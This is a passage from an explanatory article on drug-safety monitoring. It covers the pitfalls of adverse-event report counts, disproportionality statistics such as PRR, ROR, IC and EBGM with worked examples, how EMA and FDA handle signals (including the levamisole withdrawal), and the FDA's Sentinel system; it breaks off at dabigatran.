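| Reports per 100,000 users | 5 | 20 |
| Share of cases that people reported | 5% | 50% |
| Actual cases | 1,000 | 20 |
| Cases per 100,000 users | 100 | 40 |
| Cases expected without the drug, per 100,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Extra cases per 100,000 users | 0 | 30 |

Drug A has more reports of liver injury than drug B, but B has four times as many per user. However, B has had a lot of publicity, and people report half of its cases, compared with 5% of A's, so liver injury is more common among A's users. Even so, only B appears to cause any harm, because A's patients are older and sicker and would have had just as many liver injuries without the drug.

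The database would contain only the first row of this table. If the remaining rows had different figures, A could be the more dangerous drug, or the two could be equally safe. Real counts are just as hard to interpret. Lakhan found 662,612 reports naming Humira, an injected drug for rheumatoid arthritis and other immune disorders, and 492,061 naming aspirin, which far more people take. The higher count doesn't establish that Humira is more dangerous, or by how much.

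Researchers have to get the missing figures from elsewhere. *Reported safety events from ultrasound enhancing agents*, a study of drugs that make heart scans clearer, supplemented FAERS reports with records from 37 heart-ultrasound laboratories in the US state of Georgia. The laboratory records allowed researchers to calculate adverse events per 10,000 administrations, which FAERS could not provide. Statistical screening instead compares a drug's reports with those for other drugs in the same database. This avoids the need for a count of users, but duplicate reports and publicity can still distort the result.

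Users of the AEMS dashboard must acknowledge a notice that its data alone cannot be used to establish how often an event occurs or to compare rates between products. VAERS carried similar warnings during the Covid-19 pandemic, when anti-vaccine groups presented its raw count of reported deaths as evidence that vaccines had killed thousands of people. According to The Scientist, only about one in four adults in an August 2022 US survey understood that VAERS reports are unverified and that a death reported after vaccination may be unrelated to the vaccine.

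## How statistics screen millions of reports for signals

Databases such as EudraVigilance receive more reports than staff could read closely, so regulators use statistics to choose which to examine. The usual method is disproportionality analysis. Software compares how often reports about one drug mention a particular event with how often reports about other drugs mention it, and produces an alert if the difference passes a set threshold. In 2025 the EMA and national regulators generated 14,555 screening summaries covering 2,799 active substances.

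An alert means only that a drug and an event appear together in reports more often than expected. Somebody still has to read the reports and decide whether they amount to a signal.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose a database holds 500,000 reports, of which 1,000 name a certain drug. Twenty of those 1,000 mention a rare liver problem. Among the 499,000 reports on other drugs, 1,000 mention it.

| | Event mentioned | Event not mentioned | Total |
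|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | *a* = 20 | *b* = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 1,000 | *d* = 498,000 | 499,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the share of the drug's reports that mention the event, divided by the same share for all other drugs:

PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] = 0.02 / 0.002004 ≈ 10.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares. It divides the reports that mention the event by those that do not, for the drug and for all other drugs:

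ROR = (*a*/*b*) / (*c*/*d*) ≈ 10.2

For a rare event the two ratios are almost equal. Analysts calculate a 95% confidence interval for the ROR on the logarithmic scale:

ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*)

Here the interval runs from about 6.5 to 15.9. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the term 1/*a*, because *a*, at 20, is by far the smallest number in the table.

The information component (IC), which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses, starts from the number of reports that would mention both the drug and the event if the two were unrelated. The drug accounts for 1,000 of the 500,000 reports and the event appears in 1,020 of them, so the expected number is 1,000 × 1,020 / 500,000 = 2.04. Then:

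IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)] = log₂(20.5 / 2.54) ≈ 3.0

An IC of 0 means the pair appears as often as expected, and each additional point represents a doubling. An IC of 3 therefore corresponds to a ratio of about 8. The plain ratio of observed to expected reports is higher, at 9.8, because the formula adds 0.5 to both numbers before dividing.

### Why small counts need shrinkage

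Adding 0.5 has a much larger effect on small counts. If a pair has one report and an expected count of 0.01, the plain ratio is 100, which looks far more alarming than the liver problem. But a single report could easily be a coincidence or a coding error, and a large database contains many such pairs. Adding 0.5 to both numbers lowers the ratio to 1.5/0.51, or about 2.9.

Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage, because it pulls extreme ratios towards a more typical value when there are few reports behind them. William DuMouchel's gamma-Poisson method, published in 1999, uses the whole database to determine how strong the pull should be. Its result is the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM), which analysts calculate as follows:

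1. For every drug-event pair, calculate the expected number of reports, *E*, as for the IC.
2. Assume that each pair has a true reporting ratio, λ, and that the observed count, *N*, varies by chance around λ × *E*. The model for this variation is the Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of independent events.
3. Describe how λ varies across all pairs by mixing two gamma distributions, which are flexible curves for positive numbers. The software chooses the two shapes, the two rates and the mixing proportion that best fit the counts in the entire database.
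4. For each pair, use Bayes' rule to combine this overall distribution with the pair's own count. The result is an updated distribution for that pair's λ.
5. Take the geometric mean of the updated distribution as the EBGM and its 5th percentile as the EB05.

If step 3 used a single gamma distribution with shape α and rate β, the updated average would be (*N* + α)/(*E* + β). The IC has the same form, with α and β fixed at 0.5. These two values largely determine the result when *N* and *E* are small, but the pair's own reports outweigh them when *N* and *E* are large.

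To see the full method at work, suppose the software finds that 90% of pairs belong to a group with an average ratio of 1 (shape 4, rate 4) and 10% to a group with an average of 5 (shape 1, rate 0.2). These invented values give the following results:

| | One report | Liver problem |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reports | 1 | 20 |
| Expected reports | 0.01 | 2.04 |
| Observed / expected | 100 | 9.8 |
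| IC (lower 95% limit) | 1.6 (−2.2) | 3.0 (2.3) |
| EBGM (EB05) | 2.1 (0.5) | 9.2 (6.3) |

The EBGM for the single report is about 2, compared with a plain ratio of 100, while the EBGM for the liver problem stays close to its plain ratio. According to Veeva, which sells drug-safety software, there is a 5% probability that the true value lies below the EB05. The EB05 for the single report is 0.5, so the data are compatible with no association.

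Shrinkage can also delay the detection of a real harm, because it discounts the first few genuine reports as much as it discounts coincidences. *Gender and age variations in neuropsychiatric adverse events of cetirizine and levocetirizine* (2026) notes that the PRR and ROR are prone to false positives in small samples, whereas Bayesian methods produce fewer false positives but may raise a signal later.

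### Alert thresholds

In 2001 Stephen Evans and two colleagues proposed criteria for the PRR that researchers still use. A pair counts as a signal if it has at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what we would expect if drug and event were unrelated, in which case a value of 4 or more would occur a little less than 5% of the time. The liver problem meets all three criteria, with a chi-squared of about 150.

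Evans and his colleagues tried the criteria on 15 newly marketed drugs in Britain and obtained 481 alerts. About 70% were known reactions, 13% were probably due to the patients' underlying disease, and 17% needed further evaluation.

The EMA uses the ROR. *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting of Non-Serious Safety Reports to EudraVigilance* (Candore, Monzon and colleagues, 2021) describes the EMA's rule and reports tests of it. The table compares the rule with other thresholds.

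| Rule | Minimum reports | Statistical condition |
|---|---|---|
| Evans, 2001 | 3 | PRR at least 2 and chi-squared at least 4 |
| EMA, as its staff described it in 2021 | 3 for drugs under additional monitoring, 5 for others | Lower 95% limit of the ROR above 1 in at least one of five world regions |
| Uppsala Monitoring Centre | None as part of this condition | Lower 95% limit of the IC above 0 |
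| FDA researchers, 2002 | None as part of this condition | EB05 at least 2 |

The EMA's rule applies only to events on its list of important medical events, so reviewers don't spend time on minor complaints. *Evaluation and study of adverse reactions to imiglucerase* (2025) attributes the IC threshold to the Uppsala centre. The EMA began replacing its screening software in December 2025 and planned to revise its signal management guidance in 2026.

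The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) recommends a short list of "designated medical events". Reviewers should look at every report of these events, whatever the statistics show, because such events are serious and usually caused by medicines. A handful of thalidomide cases was convincing for the same reason.

### Why common events escape

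Now suppose the drug in the example causes heart attacks. Thirty of its 1,000 reports mention one, compared with 9,980 of the 499,000 reports on other drugs. The PRR is 0.03/0.02, or 1.5.

This pair fails Evans's criteria, although the drug has ten more reports of heart attack than the 20 expected. Ten extra reports of the liver problem would raise its count from about 2 to 12, six times the expected number. The same excess therefore looks much smaller when the event is also common among patients taking other drugs. This matters for drugs such as the painkiller Vioxx, which raised the risk of heart attack.

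The EMA's threshold is more sensitive, but the pair would only just meet it. The ROR is about 1.5, with a 95% interval from 1.05 to 2.2, so the pair would trigger an alert if all the reports came from one region. With 28 reports of heart attack instead of 30, the lower limit would be below 1. If the original reports were split equally between two regions, neither would trigger an alert.

In its guideline, the European Medicines Agency warns against raising the threshold for the lower limit above 1, because the reporting ratio may be low for a drug that increases the risk only modestly. Requiring more reports is a better way to reduce false alerts.

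### Masking

A drug's ratio also depends on what people report about other drugs. Suppose publicity about a second drug prompts 9,000 reports, all naming the rare liver problem. The comparison group now contains 10,000 such reports out of 508,000, or about 2%. This effect, called masking, lowers the first drug's PRR from 10 to about 1, although its own 20 reports have not changed.

Analysts can reveal a masked pair by removing the second drug's reports and recalculating the ratio. They can also exclude whole classes of report. According to *Screening for adverse reactions in EudraVigilance* (Candore, 2016), the EMA leaves litigation cases out of the ROR calculation but still uses them when it evaluates a signal. The huge number of reports on Covid-19 vaccines also raised concern about masking, and the EMA assessed how much masking they caused as part of its work on signal-detection methods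 between 2022 and 2025.

Dividing the database into subgroups may expose a pattern found only in children or in one region. But it can make masking worse if most patients in a subgroup take similar drugs. If all drugs in a class cause the same reaction, and nearly every patient in the comparison takes one of them, no single drug will stand out. The European Medicines Agency suggests also screening the whole population.

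### Chance alerts

Screening involves so many comparisons that some alerts arise by chance. Scotti, Romio and colleagues (2015) address this problem in *Should methods of correction for multiple comparisons be applied in pharmacovigilance?*. Even if no drug caused any event, the lower 95% limit of the ROR would exceed 1 for about 2.5% of drug-event pairs, or about 2,500 alerts per 100,000 pairs. Requiring a minimum number of reports removes many of these alerts.

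Analysts could instead require much stronger statistical evidence for every pair, as researchers do when they correct for multiple tests. That would reduce chance alerts but delay or prevent detection of weaker associations. An alert leads only to a review of reports, so regulators can tolerate more false alarms at this stage than when deciding whether to withdraw a drug.

When the EMA began to require non-serious reports from within the European Economic Area, Candore and colleagues tested how adding them would affect the screening. The number of alerts rose by 5.5%. They then shuffled the drugs and events in the non-serious reports, so that the combinations were meaningless, and added those instead. Alerts still rose by 4.4%, so most of the original increase could have come from the greater volume of reports.

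### Why a ratio of reports is not a risk ratio

A PRR of 10 means that the liver problem makes up ten times as large a share of the drug's reports as of other drugs' reports. It does not mean that the drug makes the problem ten times as likely. Like a raw count of reports, the PRR leaves out the number of users.

The liver problem's share of the drug's reports can change even if the number of injuries does not. Suppose 500 of the drug's 1,000 reports describe a harmless rash, and doctors stop reporting it. The liver problem then accounts for 20 of 500 reports and its PRR doubles to about 20, although no patient's risk has changed.

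When the EMA added non-serious reports, it gained 5,981 new alerts but lost 1,337 existing ones, even though the serious reports behind those were still in the database. Anaphylactic shock, a life-threatening allergic reaction, was the most frequent event among the lost alerts.

Reporting ratios have some relation to risk. The European Medicines Agency cites research that found a correlation between disproportionality measures and relative risks from epidemiological studies. But no one can use a correlation across many drug-event pairs to convert one drug's ratio into the risk to its users, because reporting habits differ from drug to drug.

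### How well the methods detect known reactions

PROTECT, a European research project involving regulators, companies and academics, compared 15 screening rules on 220 products in seven report databases. Researchers measured sensitivity, the share of known reactions that triggered an alert, and positive predictive value, the share of alerts that corresponded to known reactions. A related PROTECT database, which the EMA uses for its own tests, lists the reactions in the official product information for centrally authorised medicines.

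No rule in the comparison was best on both measures. According to Candore, changing the threshold mattered more than changing the statistic, and the ROR with a suitable threshold could roughly match the performance of any other method. Regulators can therefore choose a statistic that is easy to calculate and explain. PROTECT also found that alerts became less reliable the longer a drug had been on the market, which is one reason the EMA requires fewer reports for drugs under additional monitoring.

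Candore and colleagues later tested the EMA's rule against 37,154 listed reactions. With a minimum of five reports and non-serious reports included, the results were:

| | All listed reactions | Reactions identified or confirmed after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 30,483 | 16,523 |
| Alerts matching a listed reaction | 4,143 | 693 |
| Sensitivity | 11.2% | 25.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 13.6% | 4.2% |

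Sensitivity was only 11.2%, largely because 81% of the listed reactions had never appeared in a spontaneous report to EudraVigilance, so no screening rule could have found them. Trials may have revealed many of these reactions before approval, and doctors or coders may have entered others under a different term. According to the supplement to the paper by Candore and colleagues, 7,256 reactions had at least one report. The rule produced alerts for about 57% of those.

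The earlier slides by Candore list a sensitivity of 35.6% for the ROR with at least five reports but do not specify which reactions the calculation included, so comparing the two figures would be misleading. The European Medicines Agency advises using such results mainly to compare methods within the same database at the same time, because the results depend on the reference list and change as reports accumulate.

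Roughly six in seven of the 30,483 alerts did not match a listed reaction. Some of these could be real reactions that nobody had recognised yet, so two assessors independently reviewed 40 unmatched alerts and found no potential signals. The 40 were chosen from those with the highest reporting odds ratios among alerts that appeared only when non-serious reports were included or only when they were excluded. The result supports treating most unmatched alerts as false, although 40 is a small sample.

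Statistical screening also misses reactions that the list of designated medical events can catch. In Candore's slides, 14.2% of the pairs that involved such an event but raised no statistical alert were known reactions, almost the same as the 15.3% for pairs that did raise one. Reviewing all reports of death was much less efficient, since only 2.4% of the pairs it added were known reactions.

All these measures give each listed reaction equal weight. A rule that detects ten mild skin reactions but misses heart attacks would score well, even if the heart attacks harmed far more people. The tests by Candore and colleagues also did not measure how early an alert appeared. According to the European Medicines Agency's guideline, disproportionality methods have detected many reactions before other methods in use, but not every type of reaction.

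### Recent evaluations and machine learning

*Mining and evaluation of security alert signals of neuroprotective agents* (2025) reports much better results from a database in Jinan, China. With at least three reports, the ROR had a sensitivity of 100% and a positive predictive value of 83%, measured against alerts from the Bayesian method behind the IC rather than known reactions. The study therefore shows that two statistics based on the same counts usually agree, but both could have missed the same harm.

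Machine-learning methods can combine the reporting ratio with other information, such as how complete the reports are, and learn which combinations have indicated real reactions in the past. Their results depend heavily on the examples used for training. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real-World Evidence to Inform Decision-Making* (2025) warns that good performance on established reactions may not carry over to routine screening, because people report and record a reaction differently once it is well known. For example, a model could learn to recognise the surge of reports that follows a warning, which would not help in deciding whether to issue a warning in the first place.

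A fairer test would use only the data available before each reaction became known. According to the same paper, only a minority of reference sets include the dated, emerging signals this requires.

Methods that search medical records have similar limitations. Coste (2022), in *Methods for drug safety signal detection*, reviewed methods, including machine learning, that search routinely collected health data. No method was superior across all studies, drugs and outcomes. Only 10 of the 25 studies that evaluated performance reported results by drug and outcome, so in the other 15 an average could hide poor detection of a particular harm.

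In 2025, the EMA's methods group piloted automatic literature review, automatic case adjudication and a reference dataset of adverse reactions. These tools could speed up the work around screening even if they do not replace the reporting ratio.

### Published studies and READUS-PV

Anyone can download FDA reports and calculate thousands of ratios, and many academics publish the results. In *Traditional and innovative approaches for signal detection*, Tuccori, Bate and colleagues (2024) argue that open databases have drawn more researchers into studies they often lack the skills to do. Critics particularly object when authors treat an alert as proof that a drug caused harm, or rank drugs by their ratios as if the ratios measured risk.

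Authors have considerable freedom in choosing a threshold. *Data Mining in Drug Safety* reviewed 41 papers with clearly stated thresholds and found minimum PRRs of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. The heart-attack example, with a PRR of 1.5, would exceed the lowest threshold but not the highest. An author who tried several thresholds and published only one could make the same data look reassuring or alarming.

Some papers require several methods to agree. *Post-marketing safety surveillance and signal characterization of the novel dissociative steroid Vamorolone* (2026), on a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, counts an event as a signal only if it passes thresholds for the ROR, PRR, IC and EBGM. This removes drug-event pairs that pass only the weaker tests, but the four results are not independent confirmations because all four methods use the same reports. Duplicates, publicity or symptoms of the underlying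 disease can affect them all.

*Real-world pharmacovigilance investigation of imipenem/cilastatin* (2025) also uses four methods. It describes 19,405,008 reports as related to this antibiotic combination, but that figure evidently covers the whole database. Only 2,574 reports named the drug as the primary suspect.

In 2024 an international group of experts published READUS-PV, a guideline for reporting disproportionality studies. Authors who follow it state which database and dates they used, how they handled duplicates, how they defined the drug and the event, and which comparison group and thresholds they chose. They also discuss other explanations for the result and avoid presenting a reporting ratio as a measure of risk. These details help reviewers notice unsuitable data or a badly chosen comparison, but following the checklist does not fix either problem.

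## How European and US regulators assess a signal

In the EU, alerts that pass an initial review of the reports go to the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), the EMA's drug-safety committee, which can recommend anything from continued monitoring to withdrawal. In the United States, FDA staff evaluate potential signals internally, and the agency publishes a list of them every quarter.

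The EU created the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) through legislation passed in 2010, and the committee began work in 2012. The EU tightened the rules again that year because of benfluorex, a French diabetes drug that had damaged patients' heart valves. Each member state appoints one member, and the European Commission appoints six independent experts, one representative of health professionals and one of patients.

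### From an alert to a recommendation

The EMA monitors reports on centrally authorised medicines, together with members of PRAC. National regulators monitor the medicines they authorised themselves. If several countries have authorised the same substance, they can appoint a lead member state to watch it for all of them. The EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) divides the procedure into six steps:

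| Step | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | EMA, national regulators or companies | Notice a possible new harm, or a change in a known one |
| Validation | Whoever detected the signal | Check that the evidence justifies further analysis |
| Confirmation | PRAC's rapporteur for the medicine, or the lead member state | Decide whether PRAC should discuss it |
| Analysis and prioritisation | PRAC | Judge the urgency, appoint a rapporteur for the signal and set deadlines |
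| Assessment | PRAC | Weigh the evidence, including any new data from companies |
| Recommendation | PRAC | Propose what to do |

A signal is normally confirmed by someone other than the regulator that validated it. But if a nationally authorised substance has no lead member state, the same regulator does both, so there may be no independent check before the signal reaches the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC).

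PRAC sets its timetable according to how much the signal could affect public health or the drug's balance of benefits and risks. If it needs data from a company, the company usually has two months to reply, and PRAC then has 60 days to assess the reply. PRAC publishes its recommendation within a month of the meeting. After one meeting in 2018, companies had two or three months from publication to apply for the changes PRAC wanted. On that timetable, seven or eight months can pass between PRAC's first discussion and an application to change the package leaflet, even if everyone meets their deadlines.

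PRAC usually sends its questions to the company that originally developed the drug, because it expects that company to hold the most safety data. PRAC may ask for a cumulative review, which covers every known case of the suspected reaction, including those in EudraVigilance. Other manufacturers of the same substance can volunteer data by the same deadline. Companies that supplied data see the rapporteur's preliminary report and can comment on it before PRAC adopts a final version. The company whose drug is under suspicion therefore assembles much of the evidence, although PRAC can ask the EMA or national regulators to run their own analyses.

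PRAC may conclude that routine monitoring is enough, or ask for more information, such as a new safety study. It may also recommend a change to the product information, a letter to health professionals, educational material or an inspection.

Companies must answer PRAC's requests for data, which don't need another body's approval. A recommendation to change the terms of a centrally authorised medicine goes first to the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP), the EMA committee that also assesses applications for new medicines. For nationally authorised medicines, PRAC informs a coordination group of national regulators (CMDh). Companies then have to apply for the change, because EU law requires them to keep their product information in line with PRAC's published recommendations.

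### What happened to potential signals in 2025

In 2025 the EMA's signal team reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail, all concerning substances in centrally authorised medicines. About two-thirds came from screening EudraVigilance and most of the rest from the scientific literature. According to the EMA, the team closed 894 without validating them, kept 99 under observation, and was still reviewing 175 at the end of the year. The other 33, or 2.7%, reached PRAC.

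PRAC assessed 60 confirmed signals that year, but not all of them came from the 1,201. National regulators validated 27 of them, and the EMA's total does not include the potential signals that those regulators examined and rejected. Dividing 60 by 1,201 would therefore overstate how often a potential signal is confirmed.

A high rejection rate is expected at this stage, but these figures can't show how many of the 894 closed cases were real reactions that the team dismissed too early.

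By the end of 2025, the 60 signals stood as follows:

| Outcome | Signals |
|---|---|
| Change to the product information | 26 |
| Routine monitoring | 12 |
| Referral | 1 |
| Still under assessment in a signal procedure | 13 |
| Still under assessment in companies' periodic safety reports | 8 |

Of the 39 signals that PRAC had finished assessing, 26 led to changes to the product information. The reactions ranged from eyelash growth with the cancer drug afatinib to a severe brain infection with three cell therapies for blood cancers. One change, about a dangerous loss of white blood cells with the antipsychotic clozapine, also came with a letter to health professionals. No signal had led to a suspension or withdrawal by then.

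### The change in manufacturers' duties

Companies also look for signals, and in 2025 the EU changed what they must do with them. A 2012 regulation had required manufacturers to monitor EudraVigilance continuously and tell regulators immediately about any signal they validated there. According to the EMA's *Signal management*, the Commission agreed to test the requirement first, so from February 2018 it applied only to companies whose substances were on a short list.

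The trial produced very little. By the end of 2025, companies had sent 61 separate signal notifications. Regulators considered 13 of them valid, and one reached PRAC, in 2023.

New rules took effect in August 2025. The EMA's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026) explains that every company with a medicine authorised in the European Economic Area must now monitor EudraVigilance, as often as the drug's risks warrant. Companies no longer notify regulators separately of each validated signal. They assess the signal themselves, apply to change the product information if needed, and describe the signal in their next periodic safety report if they have to submit one.

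More companies therefore have to look for signals, but regulators may hear about some signals later. Only one of the 61 notifications reached PRAC, so little is probably lost. Companies must still alert regulators in writing if they think a signal may be an emerging safety issue, the EU's category for urgent problems. But if a company wrongly judges a signal to be minor, regulators might not hear about it until the next periodic report.

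### Referrals

In a signal procedure, regulators assess whether a drug causes a particular harm and decide what to do about it. If the harm might outweigh the drug's benefits, they can start a referral, a formal review of whether to maintain, change, suspend or revoke the authorisation. A drug whose authorisation is revoked has to leave the market. The EMA usually calls a referral a "review" in its public announcements.

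A member state or the European Commission can request a safety referral. In 2025, PRAC examined a signal about elderly people who needed hospital treatment after receiving a live chikungunya vaccine, and the Commission then requested a referral. A referral can also begin without a signal procedure. In October 2026, the EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC)* (2026) reported that the committee had started a review of Deanxit, a medicine for depression and anxiety, and a separate signal procedure on human immunoglobulins.

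PRAC's recommendation in a referral is not binding. If the review includes a centrally authorised medicine, the recommendation goes to the CHMP, which gives an opinion, and the Commission then decides. If all the medicines are nationally authorised, the recommendation goes to the CMDh. Member states carry out the CMDh's position directly if it is unanimous, and otherwise the Commission decides.

The CHMP weighs benefits as well as harms, and in June 2026 this led it to a harsher conclusion than PRAC's about Tavneos (avacopan), a drug for rare diseases that inflame the blood vessels. Vidal's *Retrait d'AMM pour TAVNEOS recommandé par l'EMA* reports that PRAC had recommended closer liver monitoring and new rules for stopping treatment, after 20 deaths in Japan and 76 reports to the FDA. The CHMP then advised the Commission to revoke the authorisation because it no longer considered the drug's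 benefit proven, after data from the main trial turned out to be incorrect and misleading. PRAC's measures might have been enough for a drug with a proven benefit.

### Levamisole, from first suspicion to withdrawal

Levamisole is a treatment for intestinal worms that patients generally take as a single dose. In 2025, four EU countries still authorised it: Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania. In rare cases it causes leukoencephalopathy, damage to the white matter of the brain that can leave people weak, confused or unable to speak properly.

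| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1994 | A conference paper links levamisole to a brain illness |
| 28 August 2025 | Romania's medicines agency requests a referral |
| 4 September 2025 | The referral begins |
| 12 February 2026 | PRAC recommends revoking the authorisations |
| 26 March 2026 | The CMDh endorses the recommendation unanimously |

According to the EMA's *Assessment report* (2026), a 1994 paper from China found that levamisole was a statistically significant risk factor for an illness resembling encephalitis, which began a month or two after treatment. Hospitals in China and Russia later described groups of 14 to 44 patients with similar brain damage.

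Doctors often failed to connect the illness with a levamisole tablet the patient had taken weeks earlier. In one Russian group of 30 patients, most first received another diagnosis, such as stroke or multiple sclerosis, and the link to the drug usually emerged only months later.

EU regulators examined whether levamisole causes brain disease because of companies' periodic safety reports on the drug rather than a statistical alert. During the first joint EU assessment of these reports, PRAC considered several serious cases, one of them fatal. It concluded that a causal link was at least a reasonable possibility, the usual EU test for listing an adverse reaction. The product information already mentioned brain disease in general terms, but PRAC wanted a full review because the damage could be severe and nobody knew which patients were at risk.

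For the referral, one manufacturer supplied 177 reports of possible brain reactions from around the world. PRAC set aside 133 of them because the patients had taken levamisole for an unapproved purpose, misused it or taken it by accident. Many of these patients were drug users, since dealers often mix levamisole into cocaine. All nine deaths were among the 133 excluded reports.

Among the remaining 44 reports, PRAC found ten serious cases in people who had taken an approved dose for an approved purpose. It judged levamisole the probable cause in nine of them and a possible cause in the tenth. Another 12 relevant cases involved people who had taken no more than 300 mg for an unknown reason. Patients worldwide had taken about 130 million courses of levamisole, but dividing the cases by that figure would not give the true risk, because cases are under-reported.

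The company's trials did not help much either. Investigators recorded no serious adverse events among the 6,799 people who took levamisole in 13 trials for worm infections. By the rule of three, that excludes only a risk above about 1 in 2,300.

The evidence that levamisole caused the brain disease was stronger because six patients became ill again when they retook it, which doctors call a positive rechallenge. One man took 150 mg, repeated the dose two weeks later, and developed brain disease within hours. He recovered only after four years. Some similar brain diseases relapse without any drug, so a recurrence isn't conclusive on its own. But PRAC also had cases with no other apparent cause, and a plausible explanation that levamisole provokes the immune system into attacking the brain. It concluded that the drug caused the disease.

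The manufacturers proposed stronger warnings, educational material for patients, and limiting levamisole to people who could not take another worm treatment. PRAC replied that these measures would reduce the number of people exposed but not the risk to each user. That is a weak argument against restriction on its own, since fewer users would mean fewer injuries. But PRAC's expert advisers could not identify any group of patients who needed levamisole. Other effective treatments were available in all four countries and worm infections there were mostly mild, so a restriction would have kept a risky drug on sale for almost no patients.

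The EMA's *Levamisole-containing medicinal products* states that member states would implement the withdrawal directly, on an agreed timetable, because the CMDh had reached consensus. The referral took less than seven months, whereas more than 30 years had passed since the Chinese conference paper. Even counting only from 2009, when a Chinese hospital published a detailed case series, most of the delay came before the referral began. Shorter PRAC deadlines would therefore have made little difference, but an earlier EU-wide review of the published cases might have saved years.

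### The FDA's evaluation and public list

In the United States, staff in the FDA's centres for drugs and for biological products regularly examine the agency's database of adverse-event reports. When they find a potential signal of a serious risk, they enter it in an internal tracking system and evaluate it. The FDA both assesses the evidence and decides what to do, without the European steps from PRAC to the CHMP or CMDh and then to the Commission or member states.

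A 2007 law requires the FDA to publish a quarterly list of the potential signals it finds in these reports. The law originally required the agency to screen the database every two weeks, but in 2016 Congress removed that interval and required the FDA to publish its criteria for listing a signal.

According to the FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, a listing means that the agency has identified a potential signal and is evaluating it. It does not mean that the FDA has concluded that the drug causes the harm, and it is not advice to stop prescribing or taking the drug. For example, a patient who stops taking an arthritis drug because it is listed with "liver failure" could relapse, and the FDA might later conclude that the drug does not cause liver failure.

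A drug's absence from the list doesn't prove that it's safe, either. The list covers potential signals found in adverse-event reports, so it may omit a harm first found in a clinical trial. The FDA also lists each signal only in the quarter when staff first identify it. Someone who checks only the latest list could miss a drug that has been under evaluation for a year.

After evaluating a signal, the FDA may decide that the drug is not associated with the risk and take no action. If an association is possible, it can require a new warning or a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), a safety programme that may restrict who can prescribe or receive the drug. It can also gather more data, and the drug may be suspended or withdrawn from the market. The agency can order some of these steps under powers it gained in 2007.

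The FDA adds the outcome to the original quarterly list and archives the list once it has dealt with every signal on it. PRAC's published recommendations include a deadline for companies where one applies, but the FDA does not commit in its list to finishing an evaluation by a set date.

The FDA records the outcome of each signal separately, so finding out how often a listing leads to action means counting outcomes across the quarterly lists. That count would not show how often the suspicion was correct, because the FDA can change a label based on the reports alone, without a trial or a study of medical records confirming the harm.

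## Sentinel and the checking of signals in health records

The FDA can check a signal against the insurance records of more than 100 million people. These records show who received a drug and which illnesses doctors later diagnosed, including illnesses that nobody reported as side effects. Analysts can therefore calculate the risk among users and compare it with the risk in another group. Epidemiologists call this active surveillance because analysts search the records of a defined population instead of waiting for reports.

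The FDA created the Sentinel System after a 2007 law required it to monitor drugs using health records. The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) reports that by April 2024 the network held 1.3 billion person-years of data under 371 million patient identifiers, 128.7 million of which belonged to people whose records were still growing. The centre runs the system under contract to the FDA, so its assessment is not independent.

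### How a query runs

Sentinel Initiative (2024) counts 13 data partners. They include Humana, Optum and several Kaiser Permanente research centres, according to the Sentinel Initiative, and universities that supply Medicare and Medicaid records. A typical query has five steps:

1. Each partner converts its records into a common format, so that prescriptions and diagnoses appear in the same kind of table everywhere.
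2. The FDA chooses a study design, and the operations centre sends the partners a program to carry it out.
3. Each partner runs the program on its own records.
4. The partners return summary results, such as the number of users and heart attacks in each age group.
5. The centre combines the summaries and reports to the FDA.

HHS, the US health department, says this arrangement reduces the need to share identifiable patient information. It also means that people who know the quirks of each set of records help interpret the results. But FDA staff can't open the records themselves when a result looks odd. They have to send another query or ask for particular patients' medical histories.

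### Modafinil in pregnancy

In 2019 the FDA reviewed an interim report from a registry of women who had taken modafinil or the related drug armodafinil while pregnant. Doctors prescribe both drugs for narcolepsy and for sleepiness caused by sleep apnoea or shift work. Babies in the registry had heart malformations more often than babies in a birth-defects programme in Atlanta. But the registry was small, and women with sleep disorders may differ from other mothers in ways that affect their babies.

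A better study needs a better comparison group, such as pregnant women with the same sleep disorders who took neither drug. The FDA studied a bowel injury linked to alosetron, a drug for irritable bowel syndrome, by comparing its users with women starting eluxadoline, which treats the same condition but has no known link to the injury.

The analysts must then define exposure. Insurance records show that a pharmacy dispensed modafinil, but not whether the woman took it. For heart malformations, the relevant prescriptions cover early pregnancy, when the heart forms. The outcome is a diagnosis in the baby's record, so the analysts need to link each mother's records to her baby's. Sentinel has such links for about 11.8 million deliveries.

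The analysts then adjust for confounding. In an invented example, 40% of the women who took modafinil have diabetes, compared with 10% of the others. Heart malformations affect 3% of babies whose mothers have diabetes and 1% of other babies, and the drug has no effect. The overall risk is then 1.8% with modafinil and 1.2% without it, a relative risk of 1.5. If the analysts compare users with non-users separately among women with diabetes and women without it, the relative risk is 1 in both groups.

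Patients differ in dozens of ways, so analysts often combine the recorded differences into a propensity score, the estimated probability that a patient with those characteristics would receive the drug. They then compare users and non-users with similar scores. This method can't correct for anything missing from the records, and insurance claims often omit smoking and body weight.

The Sentinel Operations Center reports that two analyses in 2019 and 2020 found no association between the drugs and heart malformations. The FDA then asked about other malformations, and an analysis in 2022 found no association with those either. The agency was still reviewing that result when the assessment came out in September 2025. The confidence intervals determine how far these findings rule out a risk, and they may be wide because few women take the drugs while pregnant.

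### Dabigatran and the surge of bleeding reports

The FDA approved dabigatran (Pradaxa) in 2010 to prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Like the much older drug warfarin, it makes blood less likely to clot, so both can cause serious bleeding. After dabigatran went on sale, the FDA received many reports of bleeding, some of it fatal.

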